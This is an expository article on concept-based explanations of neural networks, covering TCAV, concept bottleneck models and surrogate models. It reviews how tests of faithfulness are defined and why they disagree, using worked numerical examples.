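# Concept-Based Explanations as Proxies: Whether They Make AI Models More Transparent, and How Faithful They Are

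## What a concept-based explanation says and why it might make a model transparent

A concept-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output in terms of properties that people can name, such as "striped" or "polite", rather than the pixels or single words that other explanations point to. It gives each property an importance score, a number for how much the property counted towards the output. The approach is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make neural networks understandable to the people who use them. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) formally set out the concept-based approach for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

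The field has no strict definition of a concept. The survey *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) quotes a very broad one that covers any abstraction, such as a colour, an object or an idea. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) instead requires that an example of a concept mean something on its own, that examples resemble one another and differ from those of other concepts, and that the concept's presence be necessary for the model to predict the class correctly. The last requirement is more about the model than the concept. It is safer to keep it out of the definition, because an explanation has to establish whether a concept such as stripes matters to a classifier. Here, a concept is any property that a person can name and recognise.

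### From pixels to a label

A neural network trained to classify photographs might label one of them "zebra". We can split this network at any layer into two functions. The first, g, turns the pixels x into an activation h = g(x), the list of numbers that the layer produces for that photograph. The second, l, turns the activation into a score for every category, and the highest score decides the label. The whole network computes f(x) = l(g(x)). *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) writes a classifier in this form, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) uses the same split but calls the two parts the "encoder" and "head".

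Researchers know every weight of such a network and can compute every activation exactly and change any of them, but they still do not understand the system, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. One reason is that current networks have millions to billions of parameters, so a full trace of the arithmetic would be correct but too long for anyone to use. Another is that the numbers in an activation have no labels, so even a simple second step gives little help. In many classifiers that step is close to a weighted sum, but a reader cannot learn how the network identifies a zebra from a weighted sum of thousands of unnamed quantities. Kim and colleagues describe this as a gap between a machine's space of pixels and activations and a human space of concepts, and they treat an interpretation as a function from the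 first to the second.

An older remedy is the heat map, which colours each pixel by how strongly it affected the score. It shows where in the picture the model responds, but not what it responds to there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that identifies a bird as a Northern Flicker. The map highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. It does not show whether the classifier relied on colour or shape, or how important the head was compared with the plumage. On the zebra photograph, a map might highlight the animal's flank, and readers would supply "stripes" from what they already know about zebras.

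Kim and colleagues tested heat maps on networks where they had a good idea of what each network relied on. They trained the networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, then removed the captions to find out whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. Fifty online workers studied heat maps for two of these networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. From the maps, they identified the more important one 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50, and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. The result is evidence against heat maps, but it is not yet evidence for concepts, because the workers saw no concept scores.

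A concept explanation for the photograph would be "stripes, high importance", where "stripes" names something in the activation produced by the network's first step, and "high importance" describes what the second step does with it. In the method of Kim and colleagues, an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random pictures, finds the direction in the activations that separates them (a concept vector), and measures how the zebra score changes when the activation moves slightly along that direction. When they applied this method to GoogLeNet, a standard image classifier, the striped concept ranked as the most important for zebras in every layer where the vectors passed a significance test.

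Such a statement is a proxy in the sense that it stands in for a computation too long to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the word in nearly this sense in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where they write that an interpretation "serves as a proxy for the model's 'reasoning'". Other papers use it differently. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) applies "proxy methods" to techniques that simplify the output of complex systems, and Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) use "proxy" for an entire second network in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*.

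### The argument for transparency

The model produced the zebra label because its second step turned a particular activation into a high zebra score. Anyone who knows what in that activation raised the score, and by how much, knows something true about why the label arose. "Stripes, high importance" is meant to provide this information. A reader who has it understands the decision better than one who has only the label, even though nearly all of the arithmetic remains hidden.

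The argument is sound within its modest scope, but it depends on four conditions, each of which can fail while the others hold.

The first is naming, which requires the concept to match its label. It fails if the direction labelled "stripes" actually tracks the dry grass behind most zebras, even if the zebra score depends on that direction as heavily as stated. Labels can be wrong in this way because analysts define a concept by examples, and examples share more than one property. Kim and colleagues built a concept vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The top three pictures showed pinstripes, which suggests that the "CEO" direction had picked up suits and ties.

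The use requirement is that the output depends on each concept as much as the concept's score indicates. Suppose an explanation rates stripes high and a horse-like outline low, and the network represents both and draws on nothing else, but the second step relies on the outline and hardly at all on the stripes. The explanation then fails only the use requirement. Finding a concept inside a network doesn't show that the output depends on it. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (2022) gives the example of a model that classifies a cat as a carnivore and an explanation that cites "cat whiskers". The network may well represent whiskers without that representation being a cause of the decision. Testing this requires an intervention, such as making the network stop recognising whiskers and checking whether it still answers "carnivore".

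The next condition is coverage, which means that the listed concepts must together account for the output. An explanation fails this condition if it correctly states how much stripes count but omits the grassy background, which counts just as much. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in medicine, where sex, age and income might all score highly for a brain-disease model that also relies on a genuine biological sign nobody thought to include. Scoring concepts one at a time cannot reveal the omission. Coverage is a matter of degree and is less strict than the first two conditions. A reader who treats the list as partial still learns something true from it, but one who takes it to be complete is misled.

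That makes the last condition, reading, harder to separate from the others than it seems. Reading requires people to draw correct conclusions from the explanation. It fails if the explanation correctly lists stripes and a horse-like outline, and someone concludes from the high score for stripes that the classifier would call a striped sofa a zebra. A subtler mistake is to infer that the photograph contains stripes, because an importance score concerns what the network has detected, and a network can detect stripes in the shadow of a fence. Experiments on the model can test the first three conditions, which concern the explanation and the model, but testing reading requires experiments with people.

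### Plausible and faithful explanations

"Stripes" is an awkward example because almost anyone would have guessed it. People recognise zebras by their stripes, so the explanation is convincing before there is any evidence for it. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. An explanation is plausible to the degree that it convinces people, and faithful to the degree that it reflects how the model actually reached its output. Faithfulness is harder to define precisely, and researchers disagree over how to do it. Human approval is evidence only of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a person who could judge whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that the judge takes to be the model's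 reasoning. They write that this may be the worst case if the explanation is plausible but unfaithful.

Rane and colleagues produced a convincing but false explanation under controlled conditions, using a public collection of skin images and a network trained to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer. Earlier research had found that such networks sometimes rely on surgical ink or sticking plasters instead of the lesion, so an auditor has good reason to look for such artefacts. The team inserted a microscope lens into some of the audit images, though none of the network's training images had contained one. They then increased the share of melanoma images with a lens, which raised the correlation between lens and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94. At each stage, they used several methods to estimate how important the lens was.

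Although the network stayed the same throughout, the lens's score from a linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to detect the concept in the activations, rose with the correlation and reached 12 per cent of all the importance the probe distributed over eighteen concepts and classes. Scores from two kinds of concept vector stayed high and drifted up and down. The team's own method, which considers all the concepts together, kept the lens below 1 per cent in the last two layers. Because the network was fixed, the rise in the probe's score must at least partly reflect the audit images. This holds even if the lens's true importance is not zero, as an unfamiliar object in a picture may still disturb the output of a network that never learned to associate it with anything. An auditor with only the 0.94 dataset could not have noticed the problem and could reasonably have concluded that the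 model relies on the microscope lens.

The problem extends well beyond one artefact in one dataset. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, argue that checking a concept explanation requires a surrogate, a function that computes an output from the listed concepts for comparison with the model's output. The 2025 version of the paper reports that when they made this comparison for methods that discover concepts automatically, many visually compelling explanations were not faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) also treats faithfulness as an open problem for language models, whose explanations can be fluent prose.

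### Kinds of concept-based explanation

In their survey, Poeta and colleagues distinguish explanations that relate a concept to an output class, such as "Stripes, high importance for zebra", from those that associate it with a unit inside the network, such as "Unit 210 responds to stripes". An analyst usually arrives at the second kind by looking for the units that respond most strongly to striped pictures. Such an explanation can satisfy naming without addressing use, because it doesn't show whether the unit has any effect on the zebra score. The survey's remaining type, concept visualisation, marks the parts of an input that best represent a concept, and often accompanies one of the others.

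Concept-based methods fall into three families, according to where the concepts come from. Post-hoc methods find concepts in a model that has already been trained, so they need no retraining. The analyst may supply example pictures of a concept, sometimes as few as thirty, or may name recurring patterns that an algorithm has found, as in *CRAFT*. However, the model does not compute its output from the extracted concepts, so their importance scores rest on approximations, as *FaCT* (2025) notes. The results can also vary with the choice of examples, layer or test images even though the model stays the same. *ConceptSMILE* (2026) counts this as a reason to treat each explanation as a claim that needs auditing.

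A second family of methods builds the concepts into the model. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes the basic design, the concept bottleneck model, in which one function maps the input to a set of named concepts and another maps those concepts to the label. A network that grades knee X-rays might first estimate the joint space and other signs that doctors look for, then compute the grade from those estimates. People usually have to label the training images with the concepts, which is expensive. Some designs learn concepts without such labels, but users then have to work out what the concepts mean.

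In this design, the model seems guaranteed to use the concepts, since its output is computed from them, but the concepts may be misnamed. The number that stands for "stripes" may also carry information about the background, which the second function can use. Researchers call this leakage. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs the same testing as a post-hoc explanation, and their general warning applies well to such designs. They recall that, before later experiments cast doubt on it, researchers had credited inherent interpretability to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weight some words over others.

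In the third family, researchers train a second model to stand in for the first. Wu and colleagues did this for a model that predicts the star rating of a restaurant review. Their second network learns to give the same ratings as the original, both on real reviews and on approximations of how a review would read if one concept, such as the quality of the service, were different. An analyst can then change "service" in the second network to estimate how the original would have responded. However, two networks can give the same outputs but compute them differently, in which case inspecting the copy would not show how the original works. Wu and colleagues offer a practical solution for some situations. Their best copies predicted ratings about as well as the original, so an operator could deploy the copy instead, and the explanation would then concern the model actually in use.

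## How faithfulness is defined and why tests of it disagree

One way to define faithfulness is to ask how well someone could recover the model's output from the explanation alone. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the surrogate r does the recovering. If E(x) is the explanation for an input x, and f(x) is the model's output, then

error = average over inputs x of d(f(x), r(E(x))),

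where d is a chosen distance. An error of zero means that the explanation, fed through the surrogate, reproduces every output exactly. Suppose an explanation of the zebra photograph finds stripes at strength 2 with importance 3, and a horse-like outline at strength 1 with importance 1.5. A simple surrogate multiplies each strength by its importance and adds the results, which gives 7.5. If the network's zebra score was 8.1, the distance for this photograph is 0.6.

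The definition does not specify the surrogate r or the distance d, and a bad choice of either can make a poor explanation look good. Kumar and Ahuja want the surrogate to be simple, because it represents the arithmetic that readers would have to do to get from the explanation to the output. A large neural network might reproduce the output from the same list of concepts without helping readers understand it. They also want the surrogate to use everything the explanation states, since a surrogate that ignores importance scores cannot detect errors in them. Finally, they want the distance to cover the scores for all classes, not only the top one. When they replaced the importance scores with random numbers, their own surrogate, SURF, still picked the network's top class 97.5 per cent of the time, although its ranking of the classes barely correlated with the network's.

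This kind of definition makes faithfulness a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg had urged, instead of a yes-or-no property. An explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two must differ on some input, and anyone who looks for a counterexample will probably find one. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or region of inputs.

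### How much of the output has to match

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *UFO*, distinguish three strengths of match between an explanation and a model. The strictest requires the explanation to reproduce the model's scores for every class on every possible image, which is intractable because nobody can go through them all. A weaker one requires the same scores only on a fixed set of test images that people have labelled with concepts. The weakest requires only the model's predicted class on those images. *UFO* suggests that developers debugging a model need the full scores, while other users may only want to understand a particular prediction.

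They fitted explanations at the two weaker strengths to a network that recognises scenes, and the choice of strength changed which concepts the explanations listed. In one pair of explanations for "bedroom", when all the scores had to match, the three concepts with the largest weights were bed, building and pillow, with building counting against the class. When only the predicted class had to match, they were cap, buffet and saucepan. The team also varied whether concepts entered as yes-or-no labels, probabilities or unrestricted numbers. Across the six resulting versions, any two explanations typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts for a class. Some of this low overlap arises because the team drew up a separate list of candidate concepts for each encoding. The two bedroom explanations used the same encoding, however, so separate lists cannot account for their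 difference.

### Tests that remove part of the input

Many tests use no separate surrogate and instead alter the input to see how the model responds. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two such tests for language models. Their explanations are rationales, selections of words that supposedly decided the output. If s(x) is the model's score for the class it predicted from the full text, then

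sufficiency = s(x) − s(only the named words kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(the named words removed).

A low sufficiency figure is good because it means the named words nearly preserve the score on their own, and a high comprehensiveness figure is good because the score falls without them. Some methods rate the importance of every word instead of selecting a few. For these, the team took the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results.

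The two tests can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. For example, a model might give an input with features A, B and C the scores s(ABC) = 1, s(A) = 0.9, s(B) = 0.2, s(BC) = 0.8 and s(AC) = 0.1. One explanation names only A, and another names only B.

| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
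| B | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency and B by comprehensiveness, and both results are correct about the model. A alone nearly preserves the score, but removing it has little effect because B and C together still reach 0.8. Removing B leaves A and C, which together score only 0.1.

Such a reversal can happen only if features interact. If each feature added a fixed amount to the score regardless of which others were present, sufficiency and comprehensiveness would add up to the same total for every explanation, so an explanation that did better on one would also do better on the other. In the example, they add up to 0.3 for A and 1.7 for B. Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified independence between parts of the input as an assumption behind removal tests, without endorsing it.

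The example is also extreme because adding C to A lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.1. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that reversals can occur without such a drop. They construct a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the score, and compare three explanations of one output. One explanation is best by sufficiency, another by comprehensiveness, and the third by infidelity, which measures how inaccurately the importance scores predict changes in the model's score.

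Reversals also appear in the averages that DeYoung and colleagues published. They compared importance scores from a model's attention weights with scores from gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each word. On five of seven datasets, gradients did better on comprehensiveness and attention did better on sufficiency. The differences in sufficiency were small, at most 0.015. LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of a text, did better than attention and gradients on both tests in six of the seven datasets. The tests can therefore agree when one method is clearly ahead.

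*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) found much more disagreement when it applied two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness to explanations that language models wrote in ordinary prose. On one question-answering dataset, the tests disagreed on 48 per cent of the explanations, averaged across four models, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. One test was more lenient, but that explains only part of the disagreement, because an average of 46 explanations per model passed only the stricter test, compared with 104 that passed only the more lenient one.

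### The choices behind a test

Shanklin and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model response counts as favourable, and how to combine the results into one number. Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, without the words the explanation names, and a fall in the model's score is favourable. Sufficiency uses one with only those words, and a high score is favourable. Infidelity averages the squared errors in the predicted changes over many randomly altered inputs. Faithfulness correlation replaces random groups of features and computes the correlation between the predicted and actual falls in the score. The team rewrote eight published tests in terms of these choices while preserving how each ranks explanations.

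They conclude that the tests disagree because they measure different quantities, not just because of measurement error. An explanation can be accurate only relative to a claim, and a list of words does not specify one. The list could mean that the words are enough to produce the output, or that the output depends on them. The choice between these readings should depend on what the explanation is for. They work through one such choice for the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

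This is convincing for the eight tests. The paper also claims that all the tests share one standard of accuracy, but its framework partly guarantees this result, because it admits only tests that observe a fixed model's scores on chosen inputs. The paper mentions a rival standard, under which an explanation is faithful when the model's internal computation runs through it. A test that inspected that computation directly would not fit the framework.

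The analysis covers rationales and feature attributions, which give each part of the input an importance score, and the authors say only that it may extend to other kinds of explanation. Extending it to concepts is mostly straightforward. Since the network computes f(x) = l(g(x)), we can treat the activation h = g(x) as the input and l as the model. Removing "stripes" then means altering h and computing l again, and the tester faces the same three choices. The strengths of match in *UFO* already illustrate two of them: which images to compare and whether the right class is enough.

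Concepts complicate the choice of comparison. Unlike the words of a sentence, concept vectors can overlap, so removing stripes may also weaken the horse-like outline. A sufficiency test must also either drop or keep the part of the activation that no named concept describes. Dropping it tests coverage strictly, while keeping it lets unnamed information keep the score high. Many concept explanations describe a whole class, so the analysis must also average over images. With these additions, it applies to use and coverage but not to naming, because l responds to a direction in the same way whatever label an analyst gives it.

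### Perturbing a concept in the activations

Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, propose a test that works directly on activations, mainly for language models. They represent each concept by a function that gives its strength in an activation h. For a concept vector v, this can be the product vᵀh. They then alter the activation, recompute the output and average the change over many words of text. One alteration adds a tiny amount of v. The other removes the concept by moving h to the nearest activation at which the concept's strength is zero:

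h′ = h − (vᵀh / vᵀv) v.

If h = (3, 1) and v = (1, 1), the strength is 4. The formula gives h′ = (1, −1), which has a strength of zero. The team measures the resulting change in output using the model's training loss, the divergence between its old and new probabilities for the next word, or the score of either the predicted word or the correct word. They had seven measures of faithfulness after leaving out one combination that was too slow to compute.

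Readability is a separate measure of how easily people can understand a concept. The method collects the words that most activate the concept and calculates how similar they are in meaning. A concept activated by "north", "west" and "east" counts as readable. The best version of this measure for input words had a rank correlation of 0.70 with human ratings.

The team tried the measures on 200 concepts from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and rejected one faithfulness measure because its results varied too much between subsets of the text. The remaining faithfulness measures had correlations (Kendall's tau) of around 0.5 with one another and between 0.0 and 0.3 with the readability measures. This supports keeping faithfulness separate from how understandable a concept looks. But 0.5 is low for measures of supposedly the same property, since it means that two measures rank a pair of concepts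 in opposite orders about one time in four. Even this figure somewhat overstates their agreement, because some pairs of measures alter the activation or measure the change in the same way.

It is also doubtful that the measures capture faithfulness in the sense used here. A concept scores highly if perturbing it changes the output a lot. An explanation that correctly gave politeness a low importance would therefore score badly because its claim was true. The measured effect is still useful for testing whether a model uses a concept, but only if someone compares it with the importance the explanation claimed. Kumar and Ahuja add that deleting a concept may create an activation unlike any the model normally computes.

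### Why matching outputs is not enough

Suppose that every zebra in a set of test photographs stands on grass and no other animal does. A surrogate that relies on stripes and one that relies on grass could then match the network equally well, whichever feature the network uses. A photograph of a zebra on tarmac would distinguish them, so matching the network on all possible images is a much stronger requirement. But even a perfect match on every image would not show how the network computes its answers, because different procedures can compute the same function. For example, two programs can always agree on whether exactly one of two switches is on, even though one checks that at least one is on and that they are not both on, while the other checks for "left on, right off" and then for the reverse.

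Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "model assumption" for the claim that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Without this assumption, one cannot infer that two models reason the same way because their outputs match. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on it, and they left its merits for others to debate.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used the switch problem (XOR) to find out how many explanations can fit a single network. Their network had two hidden layers of three units, small enough to examine every part. They found 85 sub-networks that solved the problem perfectly on their own, each with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. Interventions also did not identify a single explanation. When the team changed values inside the network, the output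 responded exactly as each of two procedures for XOR predicted.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that structurally distinct sub-networks can implement the same computation, so the number of sub-networks may overstate the number of real alternatives. The two procedures remain a problem, however, because their intermediate steps differ. A better reason for caution is that the networks were tiny. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may behave differently, although in their experiments the number of explanations rose with network size and fell when they trained a network on several tasks at once.

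Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied a related gap in eleven much larger language models, asking when one model can stand in for another. They gave the models yes-or-no questions about short passages and compared how strongly each model favoured "yes", then how much that changed when they deleted one sentence at a time. Models that agreed on an answer often relied on different sentences. For a typical pair, one model's answers accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the other's, but the effects of deletion on one model accounted for 45 per cent of the variation in the effects on the other.

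Much of the agreement on answers, however, arose because both models tended to be right. For one pair, agreement was 66 per cent overall, but 42 per cent on questions whose correct answer was yes and 35 per cent on those whose correct answer was no. When both models answered correctly, the gap between answers and deletions could even reverse, so the results do not show that models always agree more on answers than on reasons. A high overall match is weak evidence about what drives either model, because it can arise simply from both being right.

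A surrogate can also match a network's outputs closely without capturing what makes the network useful. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), linear surrogates closely reproduced the outputs of networks trained to predict numerical quantities, but they predicted the real quantities less accurately than the networks did. In some cases they did worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which several incompatible explanations are acceptable so long as they predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. A surrogate that relies on the wrong one of the two concepts would be good enough for predicting labels on more photographs of zebras on grass, but it would mislead an auditor who wanted to know how the network will classify a zebra on tarmac.

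## Concept vectors: locating a concept, scoring it, and telling use from mere presence

To find out whether a classifier relies on stripes or on grass, an auditor can look inside the network instead of comparing outputs. The best-known concept-based method for this is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim and colleagues applied to zebras. TCAV measures whether the classifier uses a concept, but if the concept vector doesn't accurately represent the concept it is named for, the result can be a false claim about what the classifier uses.

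### How TCAV works

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". The analyst picks a layer, which splits the network into g and l as before, and collects one set of pictures of striped things and another of random pictures. Neither set has to come from the network's training data. Passing both sets through g gives two groups of activations.

A linear classifier then learns to separate the groups by finding a vector v and a number b such that v·h + b is positive for most of the striped pictures and negative for most of the random ones. The activations where this sum is zero form a flat boundary, and v is perpendicular to it and points towards the striped side. The concept vector for stripes is v scaled to length 1.

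The next step needs the gradient of the zebra score, ∇l(h), which lists how quickly the score changes with each number in the activation. (Here l stands for the zebra score alone.) For a photograph x, the derivative

S(x) = ∇l(g(x)) · v

is the rate at which the zebra score changes as the activation moves along v. The analyst computes it for a collection of zebra photographs, and the result is

TCAV score = share of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0.

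A score of 1 means that a small step towards stripes would raise the zebra score for every photograph. A score near 0 usually means that the step would lower the zebra score, and a score near 0.5 suggests that stripes have no consistent influence.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time, and keep the concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In one layer of GoogLeNet, vectors for "dotted" gave high scores for zebras but did not pass the test.

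The team also checked TCAV on the captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. All four networks relied on the picture to recognise cabs, and the picture scored high for that class. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture varied between networks, and the picture's score closely tracked that variation. This is good evidence that TCAV can measure whether a network uses a concept. However, the team built the caption vectors from images in which they had shuffled all the other pixels, so nothing else regularly appeared alongside the captions. Analysts who collect photographs of an ordinary concept can rarely isolate it this well.

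### Vectors that point the wrong way

A layer with only two numbers might encode stripes in h₁ and grass in h₂. If the zebra score is 3h₁, grass has no effect on it. To test whether grass matters, an analyst collects savanna pictures as examples of grass, but many of them also contain zebras. On average, these pictures are 0.6 higher in h₁ and 0.8 higher in h₂ than the random pictures used for comparison. If the two groups of activations form round clusters of the same size, the best boundary between them is perpendicular to the line joining their centres. The vector labelled "grass" points along that line, so it is (0.6, 0.8).

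The gradient of 3h₁ is (3, 0) for every picture, so the derivative along the concept vector is 3 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 1.8. Because this is positive for every zebra photograph, TCAV gives grass a score of 1, although the network does not use it. The true direction for grass, (0, 1), gives a derivative of 0 and a score of 0. The significance test does not detect this error, because only the random pictures change between runs. The score is 1 in every run as long as the savanna examples shift the vector towards stripes.

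Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found much the same problem in trained networks. They generated images of coloured, textured shapes and trained networks to recognise classes such as "striped triangles". When colour, shape and texture were independent, only stripes and triangle had high TCAV scores across several layers. When red appeared only on triangles, red scored high too, although the class was not defined by colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the team think it probably did not use red. That is not conclusive, because red reliably indicated a triangle in these images and the network could have used it as extra evidence without needing it. But the vectors for red and triangle had also become more alike, which would raise red's TCAV score even if the network ignored colour.

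Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing concept vectors with one another before trusting their scores. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the savanna example, the learned "grass" vector has a similarity of 0.6 with the stripes direction, while the true grass vector has a similarity of 0. The 0.6 would be a useful warning, but the analyst could not tell from it whether the overlap came from the example pictures or from how the network represents the two concepts.

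A vector can also point in the wrong direction even when its concept isn't correlated with any other. Suppose that stripes add 1 to h₁ and leave h₂ unchanged, while differences in lighting raise h₁ and lower h₂ by the same amount. The sum h₁ + h₂ cancels the lighting and separates striped pictures from the rest perfectly, so the classifier learns the direction (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). If the class score is 3h₂, stripes have no effect on it, but the derivative along the learned direction is positive, so the TCAV score is again 1.

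Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trace this error to the classifier's objective, which is to find the direction that best separates the two sets. That direction can differ from the one in which the concept moves the activations. In their own two-number example, the measured sensitivity changed with the direction of the noise, even though the model never used the concept. They propose "pattern-based" vectors instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, this vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In the lighting example, the variation averages out and the difference is (1, 0), which is the correct direction.

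They tested the repair on skin images with an inserted timestamp, brightened hand X-rays, and artificial birds. Because they could add or remove the concept in each picture, they could observe its true direction. In every convolutional layer of one network, the pattern-based vectors were closer to the true direction than the classifier's vectors, although the classifier's vectors were better at detecting whether the concept was present. They also measured TCAV scores for the birds, where each class had one defining part, such as a beak, that the network had to use. Pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for all three networks they tried, while classifier-based vectors fell short of that for two. The bird test can show that a score misses a concept the network uses, but not that it flags one the network ignores, because the network had to use every concept tested.

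The pattern-based vector does not fix the false alarms in the savanna example. The average difference between the two sets of pictures is exactly (0.6, 0.8), so this vector is as wrong as the classifier's. Averaging removes variation that is unrelated to the concept, but the stripes remain because most of the grass pictures also contain zebras.

### Counting signs

Even with perfect vectors, the standard TCAV score would not show how much each concept matters, because it counts how often derivatives are positive and ignores their size. If the zebra score were 3h₁ + 0.01h₂, stripes and grass would both have TCAV scores of 1, although a step towards stripes would raise the zebra score 300 times as much as an equal step towards grass. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about golf balls, for which "grass" and "dimples" could have identical scores. Kim and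 colleagues had noted that a different measure could take size into account.

A larger derivative would not show how much the stripes already in a photograph contributed to its zebra score either, because a derivative measures the effect of adding slightly more stripes. If the score levels off once stripes are clearly visible, the derivative can be close to zero even when the stripes decided the label. De Santis and colleagues instead add up gradients along a path from an activation of zeros to the actual one, then use the concept vector to calculate how much of the total belongs to the concept. In one of their examples, a network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score. Their method still depends on the concept vector, so it can assign a precise contribution to the wrong concept.

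Counting signs also makes TCAV unstable for concepts that hardly matter. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, observe that the score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in another just because the random pictures differ. They prove, for several ways of computing the vector, that its variance falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. The TCAV score, however, may still vary between runs even when N is large.

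The savanna network shows why. If the analyst finds better examples of grass, the vector might be almost exactly (0, 1), but small errors will still tilt it towards stripes or away from them. The derivative is then tiny, but its sign is the same for every photograph, so the score is either 1 or 0, depending on the direction of the tilt. More pictures make the tilt smaller but don't make its direction any more predictable. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count of signs with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 when the derivative is zero. The last column below gives the value of one such curve, the cumulative normal distribution, at the derivative of 3h₁.

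| Vector labelled "grass" | Derivative | TCAV score | Smooth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1.8 | 1 | 0.96 |
| (0.01, 1) | 0.03 | 1 | 0.51 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (−0.01, 1) | −0.03 | 0 | 0.49 |

The smooth score is stable for the three vectors that are nearly or exactly right. Standard TCAV gives 0 both to a concept with no effect and to one that always counts against the class. The smooth score fixes this by giving 0.5 to a concept with no effect. It does not correct the score for the vector from the savanna examples, which is still 0.96.

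Averaging over many runs, as Kim and colleagues recommend, also brings a neutral concept's score close to 0.5, but dividing a fixed supply of pictures among the runs leaves fewer for each. Schnoor and colleagues show that, if the derivatives are normally distributed, one vector computed from all the pictures can match the average of the separate runs with no more variance. Another setting of the curve gives the probability that the concept's influence is positive. Neither version measures the size of the influence, since an analyst can be almost certain that a very small effect is positive.

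### Other pictures and other layers

The choice of example pictures can matter more than the choice of random ones. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) explained one scene-recognition network using two public image collections, ADE20k and Pascal, both labelled for objects and their parts. It computed vectors for the same 32 concepts from each collection. Both sets detected their concepts well, on average ranking a picture with the concept above one without it about 92 per cent of the time in ADE20k and 88 per cent in Pascal. Yet the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept averaged less than 0.1, which means they were almost unrelated.

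Explanations of the same network that did not use TCAV also changed with the collection of pictures. The team fitted weighted sums of concepts to the network's predictions. For a hockey arena, the top concepts included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink with ADE20k, but were a plaything and a road with Pascal. The team also labelled 123 of the network's units by the concept each responded to most. Sixty received very different labels from the two collections, including one labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The team suspect this happens because concepts occur at different rates in the two collections. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5 per cent of those in ADE20k. They suggest choosing a collection that resembles the network's training data.

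That advice reduces the problem, but good detection is still weak evidence that a vector has the right direction. A layer has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so many different directions can separate the same pictures. Any of them can detect the concept, but they can give different TCAV scores, because the score depends on the derivative along the chosen direction.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also ask whether the named concepts could be steps towards the decision. An explanation of "bathroom" might list a toilet, a shower and a bathtub, which suggests that the network first recognises these objects and then infers the room. When the team trained linear classifiers on a standard network's features, each of these objects was harder to recognise than "bathroom". This casts doubt on that order, though the evidence is indirect because the features came from a different network, trained on another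 set of pictures.

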